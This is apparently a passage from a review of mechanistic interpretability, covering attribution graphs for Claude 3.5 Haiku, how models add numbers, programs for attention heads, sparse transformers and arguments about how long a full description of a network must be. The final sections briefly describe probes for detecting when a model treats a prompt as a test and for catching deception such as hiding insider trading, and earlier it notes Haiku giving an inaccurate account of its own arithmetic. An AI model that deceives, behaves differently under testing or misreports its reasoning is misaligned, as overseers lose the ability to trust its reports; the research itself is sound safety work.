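Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

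A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder has a similar design, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. That makes it a candidate for step 2 of the argument, which requires a description that can run instead of the network.

### A partial replacement for Claude

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one they trained for an experimental 18-layer language model had 10 million features. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million. On average, 88 features were active at each token in the first and 235 in the second.

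They call the network with features in place of its MLPs a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so the two probably agree more often on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues, however, counted a program as a translation only if it matched the network on 90% of inputs. The features for Haiku rebuilt the MLP outputs less accurately, with an average error of about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

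To study a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model on it, record the difference between each MLP's output and the features' version of that output, and add the difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention weights and layer normalisation at their values from that run. The corrected model matches the original's output exactly, but only by construction and only for that prompt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's trivial explanation, the trace of a network's own computation, is exact in the same way, but the corrected model improves on it because many of its parts have names.

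With so much held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Each earlier feature adds its activation multiplied by a weight, and the tokens and error terms also contribute. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on their measure of completeness, which is lower when more of the influence comes from error terms or deleted nodes. The score fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes and to 0.58 at 27.

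Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap is much like an interchange intervention, and it is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

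Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making such graphs of openly available models. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

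The graphs are incomplete partly because they don't explain where the model attends. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another. The copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered includes the missing step of finding an earlier position that came right after the current token. In RASP's terms, an attribution graph includes the results of select operations but not the conditions they test.

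A feature can also cover less than its name suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that seemed to mean "say 'during'" covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. In a program, a variable has to mean the same thing each time it appears. The researchers work around this by manually grouping related features to suit the prompt.

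### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is one of the easiest cases to check, because researchers can run all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones activate each feature. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku "36+59=", they found three main paths.

Two of the paths estimate the size of the answer, one more precisely than the other. For example, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The third path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the estimate and the last digit together give the right answer.

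The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of groups of features. Interfering with the size features left the last-digit path mostly intact, and vice versa. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from adding 6 to itself, but it gave 91. The graph shows which parts of the answer depend on which features, but it does not reliably predict the answer after those features are changed.

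The feature for "6 and 9" acts like an entry in a lookup table, and the model needs such a step because of how its units work. A single unit that detects when two digits add up to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Each digit contributes separately to the unit's total. These two problems involve the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both totals in the first pair pass the threshold, at least one in the second pair must pass it too. The unit would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. This limitation, which ordinary code doesn't have, is also why exclusive or needs hidden units.

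Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku also uses the "6 and 9" feature outside arithmetic problems, for example when it predicts the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in an academic citation. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This reuse is one of the more program-like things found in a language model, since programmers also write a piece of code once and call it wherever they need it.

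Haiku's answer when asked how it got 95 was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features show no sign of this method, which is how people explain addition in the text the model learned from. So a model's readable account of its own computation is not necessarily a translation of it, even when the method described would give the right answers.

### A bag of heuristics or a helix

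Two other groups had studied addition in openly available models and described it differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion). It found a circuit in Llama 3 that accounted for 96% of the model's arithmetic performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. In the circuit's middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high performance.

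Many of these units follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, along with those of its neighbours. Other units respond to different properties of the numbers, and the model outputs 158 because their combined effect raises its score the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a general algorithm and a memorised list of answers. They matched 91% of the most important units to at least one type of rule, but the match can be loose, since a unit counts if the problems that activate it overlap with those the rule predicts by more than 60%.

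In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia with 6.9 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion represent each number as a position on a line and on four circles. Counting up takes you once around a circle every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, depending on the circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this representation a generalised helix. They propose that the models add by combining the angles, as in the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer. The table shows how this works for 36 + 59, measuring angles in turns and dropping whole turns from the sum.

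| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | the answer is odd |
| Every 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| Every 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | it ends in 5 |
| Every 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | its last two digits are 95 |

The smaller circles are needed to correct errors in the largest one, shown in the last row. An error of one hundredth of a turn on the largest circle changes the answer by 1, while the same error on the circle for 10 changes it by only a tenth.

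To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on the wrong problem and replaced its activations for one number with the helix's version of the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations, so the helix reproduced about 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which partly answers Sutter and colleagues' worry that a flexible enough map can fit anything. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix reproduced only about 66% of the effect. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions did better than the helix, so numbers probably have other structure that the helix leaves out.

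The two groups studied almost the same models, so at least some of the difference must come from how they described them. Ameisen and colleagues regard the accounts as largely compatible. The circle for 10 provides the last digit, while the line and the largest circle provide the approximate size. But they also found features for answers that start with a particular digit, such as 9, which the circles don't describe well. The accounts differ in whether they describe what units do individually or together. Williams and colleagues would use whichever helps more, but someone who wants a translation has to choose one or show how to derive it from the other.

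### Whether overlapping heuristics are a program

The main idea in Haiku's method fits in three lines:

- rough = an estimate of a + b, wrong by at most 4
- last = the last digit of a + b, looked up from the last digits of a and b
- answer = the number nearest to rough that ends in last

Any competent programmer could read or write this, but Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the models use "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". They later suggest calling these a "graph of heuristics" rather than a "bag" of them, because simple rules feed into more precise ones.

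A large set of overlapping rules can still be a program in the sense that steps 1 and 2 need. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation also added up many rough judgements, and it was readable. The 18-layer model's set of rules is larger. It has 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition alone, and the first of the three lines above stands for a large share of them. People chose each term in Stockfish's evaluation and knew what it meant, whereas researchers had to work out the meanings of the model's features afterwards and sometimes got them wrong. From examples of text, they concluded that the "6 and 9" feature detects any sum ending in 5, and they noticed the mistake only because they could test every addition problem. They expect labels to be worse for subjects such as refusing a harmful request, where nobody can list all the cases.

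The short program also doesn't reproduce GPT-J's mistakes. GPT-J gets 80.5% of the 10,000 addition problems right, so any program that adds correctly has a fidelity of 80.5% on them, even "Answer = a + b", which doesn't describe how GPT-J adds. To predict which problems GPT-J gets wrong, a program would need the ranges and strengths of individual rules, and it would soon be as long as the part of the network it described.

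### Python programs for attention heads

Attribution graphs leave attention unexplained. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to describe it in ordinary code. They used a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python program for each attention head in four older or smaller models: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They showed the writing model which tokens a head attended to in sample sentences from TinyStories, a collection of stories in simple English. It then wrote a function to predict the head's attention in new sentences, and could revise the function once after seeing where its predictions were best and worst. Generating all the programs cost about $150.

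Hayes and colleagues score a program by overlap. For every pair of tokens, they take the smaller of the real and predicted attention weights, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the previous token and 0.3 to the first, and a program predicts that all of it goes to the previous token. The smaller weights are 0.7 and 0, and the larger ones are 1 and 0.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The measure is strict, since an overlap of 70%, the highest median they report for the models other than BERT, means that a program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

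Their figures are not fully consistent. They report fewer than 1,000 programs in the collection in one place and 1,664 in another, perhaps because many programs were never the best match for any head. GPT-2's average overlap is 69% in the main text but 61% in the appendix. For almost every head, the best-fitting program was written for a different head. When each head was matched with the program written for it, the average overlap was 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. The best-fit programs are therefore more a catalogue of common patterns than an analysis of each head, and many mainly attend to the first token.

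Matching a pattern is only useful for step 2 if the model still works with the program in place. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average in the best case they report. Scores on six multiple-choice tests did not fall significantly until they replaced 30–40% of the heads. They conclude that their programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

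That conclusion looks too strong in light of another test in the same paper, in which the researchers deleted the same heads without replacing them. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. Scores on the multiple-choice tests were nearly the same for both methods until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been deleted or replaced. If a model does as well without a head, we learn little about a program by putting it in that head's place. Replacement does work better than deletion once more important heads are involved, and by perplexity it works better at every level in GPT-2 and the 3-billion-weight Llama. Programs for the wrong kind of head did far more harm than deletion, so the pattern clearly matters.

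A program that perfectly reproduced a head's attention pattern would capture only part of the head's computation. The pattern gives the positions that the head takes information from, while other learned matrices determine what information it takes and what it does with it. Hayes and colleagues leave those matrices and all the MLPs in place. In GPT-2, the matrices that produce attention patterns hold about a sixth of each layer's weights, so programs for 40% of the heads replace about 7% of the weights in the layers.

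The programs may not follow the heads' algorithm either. A head works from the activations of the layer below, while a program works from the text itself. Some programs can also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard English parser is a trained neural network. When a short program uses this parser to get a sentence's grammar, another neural network is still doing part of the computation.

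### Transformers with few connections

Another option is to train a language model that is easier to read, as Zhang and colleagues did for simpler tasks with their Discrete Transformer. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a unit cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

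The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do each one, with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one unit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The circuit is close to a RASP program with one select and one aggregate.

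Researchers can also use a readable circuit to predict a model's mistakes. One model computed how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers saw that a long list would dilute this average, and tests confirmed that long lists made the model close too few brackets.

Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion weights. Part of the inefficiency comes from using chips designed for dense tables of numbers, and better hardware might reduce it. But if networks rely on superposition to represent so many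 features at a given size, a model without it may always have to be larger.

### The position in late 2026

In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described how Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. A simple program could do this by starting a new line whenever the next word is longer than the space left. Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and attention heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the line's width to estimate the remaining space. Inserting certain character sequences made the model miscount. As with addition, describing the whole curve took far fewer words than listing the features along it, so some of the length of a feature-by-feature account may come from the method rather than the network.

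These are still individual mechanisms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka acknowledge that most research in the field addresses only fragments of its main goal of reverse-engineering a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review, describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. It lists incompleteness and scalability among the open problems. It also treats complete mechanistic understanding as the aim of one of six research orientations, and contrasts this with a pragmatic orientation that judges interpretability by its usefulness on particular safety tasks.

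## 2019 to 2026: the argument run in reverse, and how long a full description must be

The five steps start from the premise that people can interpret a network and conclude that people could have written it by hand. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd can argue in reverse that nobody can fully interpret the network, because nobody could have written it by hand. Von Neumann suspected in 1948 that some networks might be their own shortest description, and since 2019 several writers have tried to turn that suspicion into an argument.

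### A short recipe with a long result

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand them. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued from this contrast that a trained network may have no compact description beyond the architecture, objective, learning rule and data that produced it.

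Their reason is that most of what a network learns comes from the world, which is full of details that can't be derived from general principles. Adults know, for example, that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. A description of a network that has learned such details is incomplete if it leaves them out.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have written instructional books on Go for centuries without finding a short set of rules for judging a position. Lillicrap and Kording think the useful rules for Go are "heavy tailed", meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still matter a great deal. Suppose the second most useful rule is worth 1/2 as much as the first, the third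 1/3 as much as the first, and so on for a million rules. The first ten rules then supply only about 20% of the total value, and the first thousand about 52%. If each rule were worth half as much as the one before it, the first ten would supply 99.9%.

They present this as a conjecture. The closest they come to a measurement is that researchers who compressed networks trained on ImageNet photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many for people to read. They say it would count against their view if programmers had an intermediate language in which they could write a powerful network directly, without training it. Olah's program for building curve detectors did this in 2021 for a small part of one network. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes another partial exception, a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to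 judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The hard part of this task is finding which points in the two images show the same spot. By tracing the weights, they found that the network mostly used negative weights to suppress wrong matches, rather than positive weights to detect right ones. This describes the strategy compactly, but not in enough detail to rebuild the network.

The recipe is short only if we leave out the data. GPT-3's training text came to roughly 300 billion tokens, which take up 600 GB at two bytes each, while its weights take up 350 GB, also at two bytes each. Compression would shrink both, but the recipe with its text would still be long.

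AlphaZero is different, because it learned Go and chess only by playing against itself. Its recipe is the training code, the rules of the game and the starting value of a random number generator. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, running the recipe again produces the same weights. So the network has an exact description that is probably a few pages long, but someone who has read all of it still doesn't know why the network prefers one move to another.

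### Cheng's proof by contradiction

Expert systems were the leading form of AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they said as if-then rules for a computer to follow. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses them in an argument with six moves:

1. Suppose people can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of readable rules describes what it does on every input.
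3. A set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does.
6. This contradicts the second move, so people can't fully explain the model.

The LessWrong critic, who said in 2023 that a fully interpreted network is basically GOFAI, would have accepted the first three steps of Cheng's argument. But the critic inferred that people could have looked for the program directly, while Cheng infers that no such program exists. Cheng adds that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

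The argument depends on "expert system" meaning the same thing in the third and fourth moves, but the third covers every possible set of readable rules, while the fourth covers only the sets that people managed to write, because only those have a track record. The failure of hand-written rules shows that interviewing experts is a poor way to find good rules. Cheng's reasoning also implies that a network's advantage over such rules can't be expressed in rules, but Towell and Shavlik's promoter problem is a counterexample. The trained network did better than the biologists' rules, yet Towell and Shavlik extracted a short set of rules from it that was about as accurate as the network.

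A language model on a digital computer also follows a finite set of exact rules, which state what to multiply and add. Some set of rules can therefore do everything the model can, so Cheng's argument has to depend on what "readable" means. If it means that a person can understand each rule separately, the set can be any length. XCON, an expert system that configured orders for VAX computers, had more than 10,000 rules, but we can't infer much from it about what a billion rules could do. If "readable" means that a person can understand the whole set, a language model very likely has no readable description. The obstacle is then length, which also made Cyc's tens of millions of statements unreadable.

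Cheng also tries to rule out help from machines, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from explaining itself and that using a larger model leaves the larger one to be explained. Neither argument is convincing. Gödel's theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove, but a program can still contain a full description of itself, as programs that print their own source code do. And people don't need to understand how a larger model found an explanation if they can test the explanation, which was also the idea behind Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

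Even if the proof worked, it would show only that the rules miss some abilities, not that they miss every valuable one. A model's ability to copy a name from earlier in a text is useful, for example, and researchers can largely explain it. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are worth having, for science and for safety.

### Whether coupling is the obstacle

Cheng's better defence is that some knowledge is impossible to write down in principle, however many rules are used. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text more than 2,000 years old. The right angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment ago, which depends on the previous angle. Each quantity varies continuously, and the best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng argues that if-then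 rules split this knowledge into separate cases, but it exists only as a whole. The argument draws partly on Smolensky's view that symbolic accounts of intuition are approximations.

This is a fair objection to if-then rules, but programs can also contain formulas. A complete table of cases for ten coupled quantities, each divided into ten levels, has ten billion entries and is still coarse. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule couples two continuous quantities so that the effect of each depends on the other. It fits on one line as a formula, whereas a table with 100 levels for each quantity would have 10,000 entries. Newton's law of gravitation couples the motion of every planet to every other and also fits on one line, although working out its consequences takes a great deal of calculation.

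So people can write down coupled quantities if the coupling follows a pattern they have notation for. They probably can't write down a system of thousands of quantities in which each pair interacts in its own way, because every interaction needs its own number. A language model may well be such a system, but then the explanation is again how much there is to write, which is the explanation Cheng set out to replace.

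### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) offers a theorem about description length that does not depend on the history of expert systems. It is based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on some fixed general-purpose computer. Choosing a different computer changes K(f) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other.

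In the complexity gap theorem, a model f and its explanation g are functions from inputs to outputs. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where the constant c depends only on the computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The proof takes three lines:

- Suppose g is that much simpler and still agrees with f on every input. Then f and g are the same function.
- The shortest program for g therefore also computes f, so K(f) is at most K(g).
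- But K(g) was supposed to be smaller than K(f), which is a contradiction.

The proof works even if c is 0. The theorem is correct, but it does little more than restate the definition of K. It also compares the explanation with the shortest possible program for the model, which can be far shorter than the network. For example, a one-line program matches Telgarsky's zigzag network exactly, which is consistent with the theorem. For AlphaZero, K can't be much more than the length of its training recipe. No general method can calculate K, so in practice people know only an upper limit for a large network, such as the size of its weights.

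The theorem guarantees at least one wrong answer but doesn't determine how many there are. Consider a function on 20-bit strings that gives the string's parity, except on 1,000 randomly chosen strings, where it gives the opposite. Identifying the exceptions among the 1,048,576 possible strings takes about 11,500 bits, so for almost every choice of exceptions, any exact program must be about that long. A program that always answers with the parity is thousands of bits shorter and agrees with the function on 99.9% of strings.

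Rao has a stronger result for random functions, such as a table that assigns yes or no to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits by coin toss. Rao claims that, for nearly every such table, any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the table gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. This can't be right, because an explanation could copy three-quarters of the table, answer "no" to everything else, and be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. The counting argument behind the result does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. In any case, a language model isn't a random table, since it learned from highly structured text.

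Local explanations, which cover only inputs close to a given one, can be very short. Suppose a model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Then the output at the given input is within δ of the output at every input up to δ/L away, so a single number is enough. Rao claims that explanations stay short for larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof doesn't count the space needed to store the model's values in each part of the neighbourhood.

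The range of inputs matters in a similar way. For outputs that vary smoothly, Rao shows that the length of an explanation with error δ need only grow roughly as (1/δ)ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions the data occupy. If δ is 0.1 and the data lie on a 10-dimensional surface in a 1,000-dimensional space, this gives about 10¹⁰ instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but even 10¹⁰ is much too long to read.

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error. The theorem supports this at most for the error on the worst input. If error instead means the share of inputs that an explanation gets wrong, the parity example shows that a short explanation can have negligible error.

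### A hundred and forty books

The larger of Meta's first two Llama 3 models has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. A long book is about 1 MB of plain text, so the weights take up as much space as 140,000 long books. A description a thousand times shorter would still fill 140 books. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish them in a little over six months, but would also have to remember how lines in different books affect each other.

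The weights certainly take up more space than they need. Engineers often store such models at 4 bits per weight with little loss of ability, which reduces 140 GB to 35 GB. A large part of what remains could be facts. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. They found that the models could store about 2 bits of it per weight. At that rate, 70 billion weights could hold 17.5 GB of facts, though nobody has measured how much of that capacity a real model uses. Lillicrap and Kording roughly estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of object, with possibly megabytes of information about each. One megabyte per category would come to 30 GB.

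A 17.5 GB list would be much easier to work with than a procedure of the same length. People use encyclopedias and databases without reading all of them, because each entry makes sense by itself and can be checked or corrected without rereading the others. If a language model amounted to a short procedure and a vast list of facts, step 3 of the original argument would be close to true for it. Anyone could read any part of the program, though nobody could read all of it. This is much like the middle ground that people suggested to Byrnes.

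There is evidence against such a clean division. Playing Go requires hardly any facts about the world, since the rules fit on a page, but nobody has found a short procedure for judging a position. In language models, even a task with a very short procedure can have a long implementation, as two-digit addition does in Anthropic's 18-layer model, though a better method of description might shorten the account. A good part of the 140 books might therefore have to be about judgement, and a reader couldn't take those entries one at a time because they affect each other.

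### What a variable's name is worth

Even if someone did write the 140 books, they would be useful only if the words in them meant what they appeared to mean. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argued that people overrate symbolic systems because they read too much into the names in them.

Wentworth's example is a small causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because its variables have familiar names, but the mathematics doesn't depend on those names. The same diagram could describe how the season affects a person's room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If random strings replace the names,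 the system behaves as before, but a reader has to work out what each variable stands for, as with the hidden units of a network. Wentworth regards this as the central problem of interpretability, and thinks people are no better at solving it for logic or probability than for networks. He suggests that unlabelled units have an advantage, since they don't give anyone a false sense of understanding.

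Fodor and Pylyshyn complained in 1988 that the labels on a network's nodes were only there for the reader. Wentworth in effect made the same complaint about symbolic programs. The names in hand-written code can be wrong too. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced thruster figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds, even though both programs were readable and had a sensible name for the quantity.

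Several people who replied to Wentworth accepted the point but thought he had overstated it. One commenter compared the number of unlabelled parameters that each approach needs. If a symbolic model solves a problem with 5 and a network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the symbolic model may still be easier in some sense, but nobody can understand either. The commenter suggested that the title make the more modest claim that systems based on logic and probability can also be giant inscrutable messes.

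Another reply was that researchers would make great progress if they found that a network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on a huge diagram of causes, even if they couldn't read the diagram. They would have learned the method, which anyone who builds such a diagram directly knows from the start. This seems right, so translation has value whatever the variables are called. The three-line program for the most frequent letter would still show that the network averages and compares if its variables were called "p" and "q".

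A third objection was that people already build large symbolic models and understand them well enough, even when the models are too complicated for one person to know completely. The examples given were the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator. The Linux kernel, with around 40 million lines of code, is another. Its developers manage because people divided it into parts and chose the names as they wrote it, and because thousands of developers each maintain a small piece. A program that a machine extracted from a language model would not come with people who had divided it up, chosen its names and maintained its pieces. Someone else in the discussion doubted that a model of the whole world would be as readable as such software, since it might be a billion times more complicated than the small learned programs that people could still read.

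Translating a network therefore requires testing the names given to its variables. In the exclusive-or network, "both" is a good name because swapping the unit's value has the effect we would expect from the name. When researchers named Haiku's "6 and 9" feature from examples of text alone, they got it wrong. A translation with a million variables would need a million such tests, and most would involve subjects less orderly than arithmetic.

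### Counting the bits in an explanation

If explanations can differ in length, accuracy and the work it takes to connect their parts to familiar ideas, it would help to have one measure for all three. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a version of description length. In statistics, the minimum description length principle favours the theory that gives the smallest total when we add the length of the theory to the length of the data as encoded with its help. Gauderis and colleagues treat the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the theory:

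total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections that recover the network's behaviour

In the parity example, the explanation is one short line and the corrections are the 11,500 bits that list the exceptions. The complexity gap theorem means that the combined length of the explanation and corrections can't fall much below K, but it doesn't prevent a short explanation from covering nearly everything of interest. Gauderis and colleagues therefore let the user decide how much error is acceptable and look for the shortest explanation within that limit, instead of minimising the combined length. The limit applies to each part of the network that the explanation covers as well as to the final output, so getting the output right isn't enough.

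They estimate the explanation's length in two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the network's components and the connections between them. Their example is a small network with 64 inputs that identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection.

| Description | Weights | Components and connections | Total bits |
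|---|---|---|---|
| One table that links every input to every output | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Separate parts for animal and colour, but the colour part also reads the animal part's hidden units | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Separate parts, without that link | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest, and a person would also find it the clearest because it shows that the network handles animals and colours separately. It is only 80 bits shorter than the second description, but it leaves out a connection that would have misled a reader.

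The second part is the number of bits needed to connect the components to ideas that people have. It would be large for Sutter and colleagues' matches between programs and random networks, because connecting each program to its network took a large trained map. A shorter description is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits in the first part as it adds in the second, which Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion. They acknowledge that the size of the second part depends on the reader and that they have no general way to calculate it. Instead, they choose an encoding that gives short codes to the kinds of component people find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the encoding ranks components exactly as people would, every shortening helps. But someone still has to find out empirically how people would rank them.

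They also point out that the standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could run AlphaZero's training code, examine the resulting network and predict its every move, so the code would be an excellent explanation of how AlphaZero plays. For people, the code is only a way to make another copy of the network. Gauderis and colleagues mention a possible replacement from 2026, epiplexity, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

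## 2023 to 2026: interpretability that does not need a translation

People who look inside a neural network may want to know whether a chatbot is lying, or why it behaves better when someone tests it. Most of them do not want a description of the whole network, so for these aims it may not matter that one would fill 140 books.

### Five methods and what they assume

We can rank the main methods by how much each has to assume about the network.

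| Method | What researchers get | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A detector for one property | The activations carry information about the property |
| Steering vector | A change in behaviour | Shifting the activations in one direction has a predictable effect |
| Causal claim about one component | A statement of what the component contributes | The component does the same job wherever it is active |
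| Circuit for one task | A description of how the network does the task | A small part of the network does the task, in steps people can follow |
| Complete account | A description of everything the network does | People can understand everything important in the network |

Explaining a network completely requires that the whole network can be rewritten as a simpler program. Finding a circuit requires this only for the network's behavior on one task, and the other three methods do not require it.

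A probe and a steering vector can come from the same calculation, which doesn't require knowing how the earlier layers produced the activations. Suppose a layer has two units, and researchers want to know whether a model treats a prompt as a test. They average the activations over prompts that look like tests, which gives (3, 1), and over ordinary prompts, which gives (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1). For a probe, they multiply the two activations by 2 and −1 and add the products. The total is 5 for the average test and 0 for the average ordinary prompt, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. To steer the model, they subtract (2, −1), which turns (3, 1) into (1, 2), so the later layers receive the same activations as they would for the average ordinary prompt.

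### A probe for deception

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe to detect deception in a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights. One of their training sets came from prompts that told the model either to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probe in more realistic situations, such as one in which the model hides insider trading. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The probe has about 8,000 weights and does not describe how the model decides to deceive or what the model does next. The researchers still thought the probe was too unreliable to be a robust defence.

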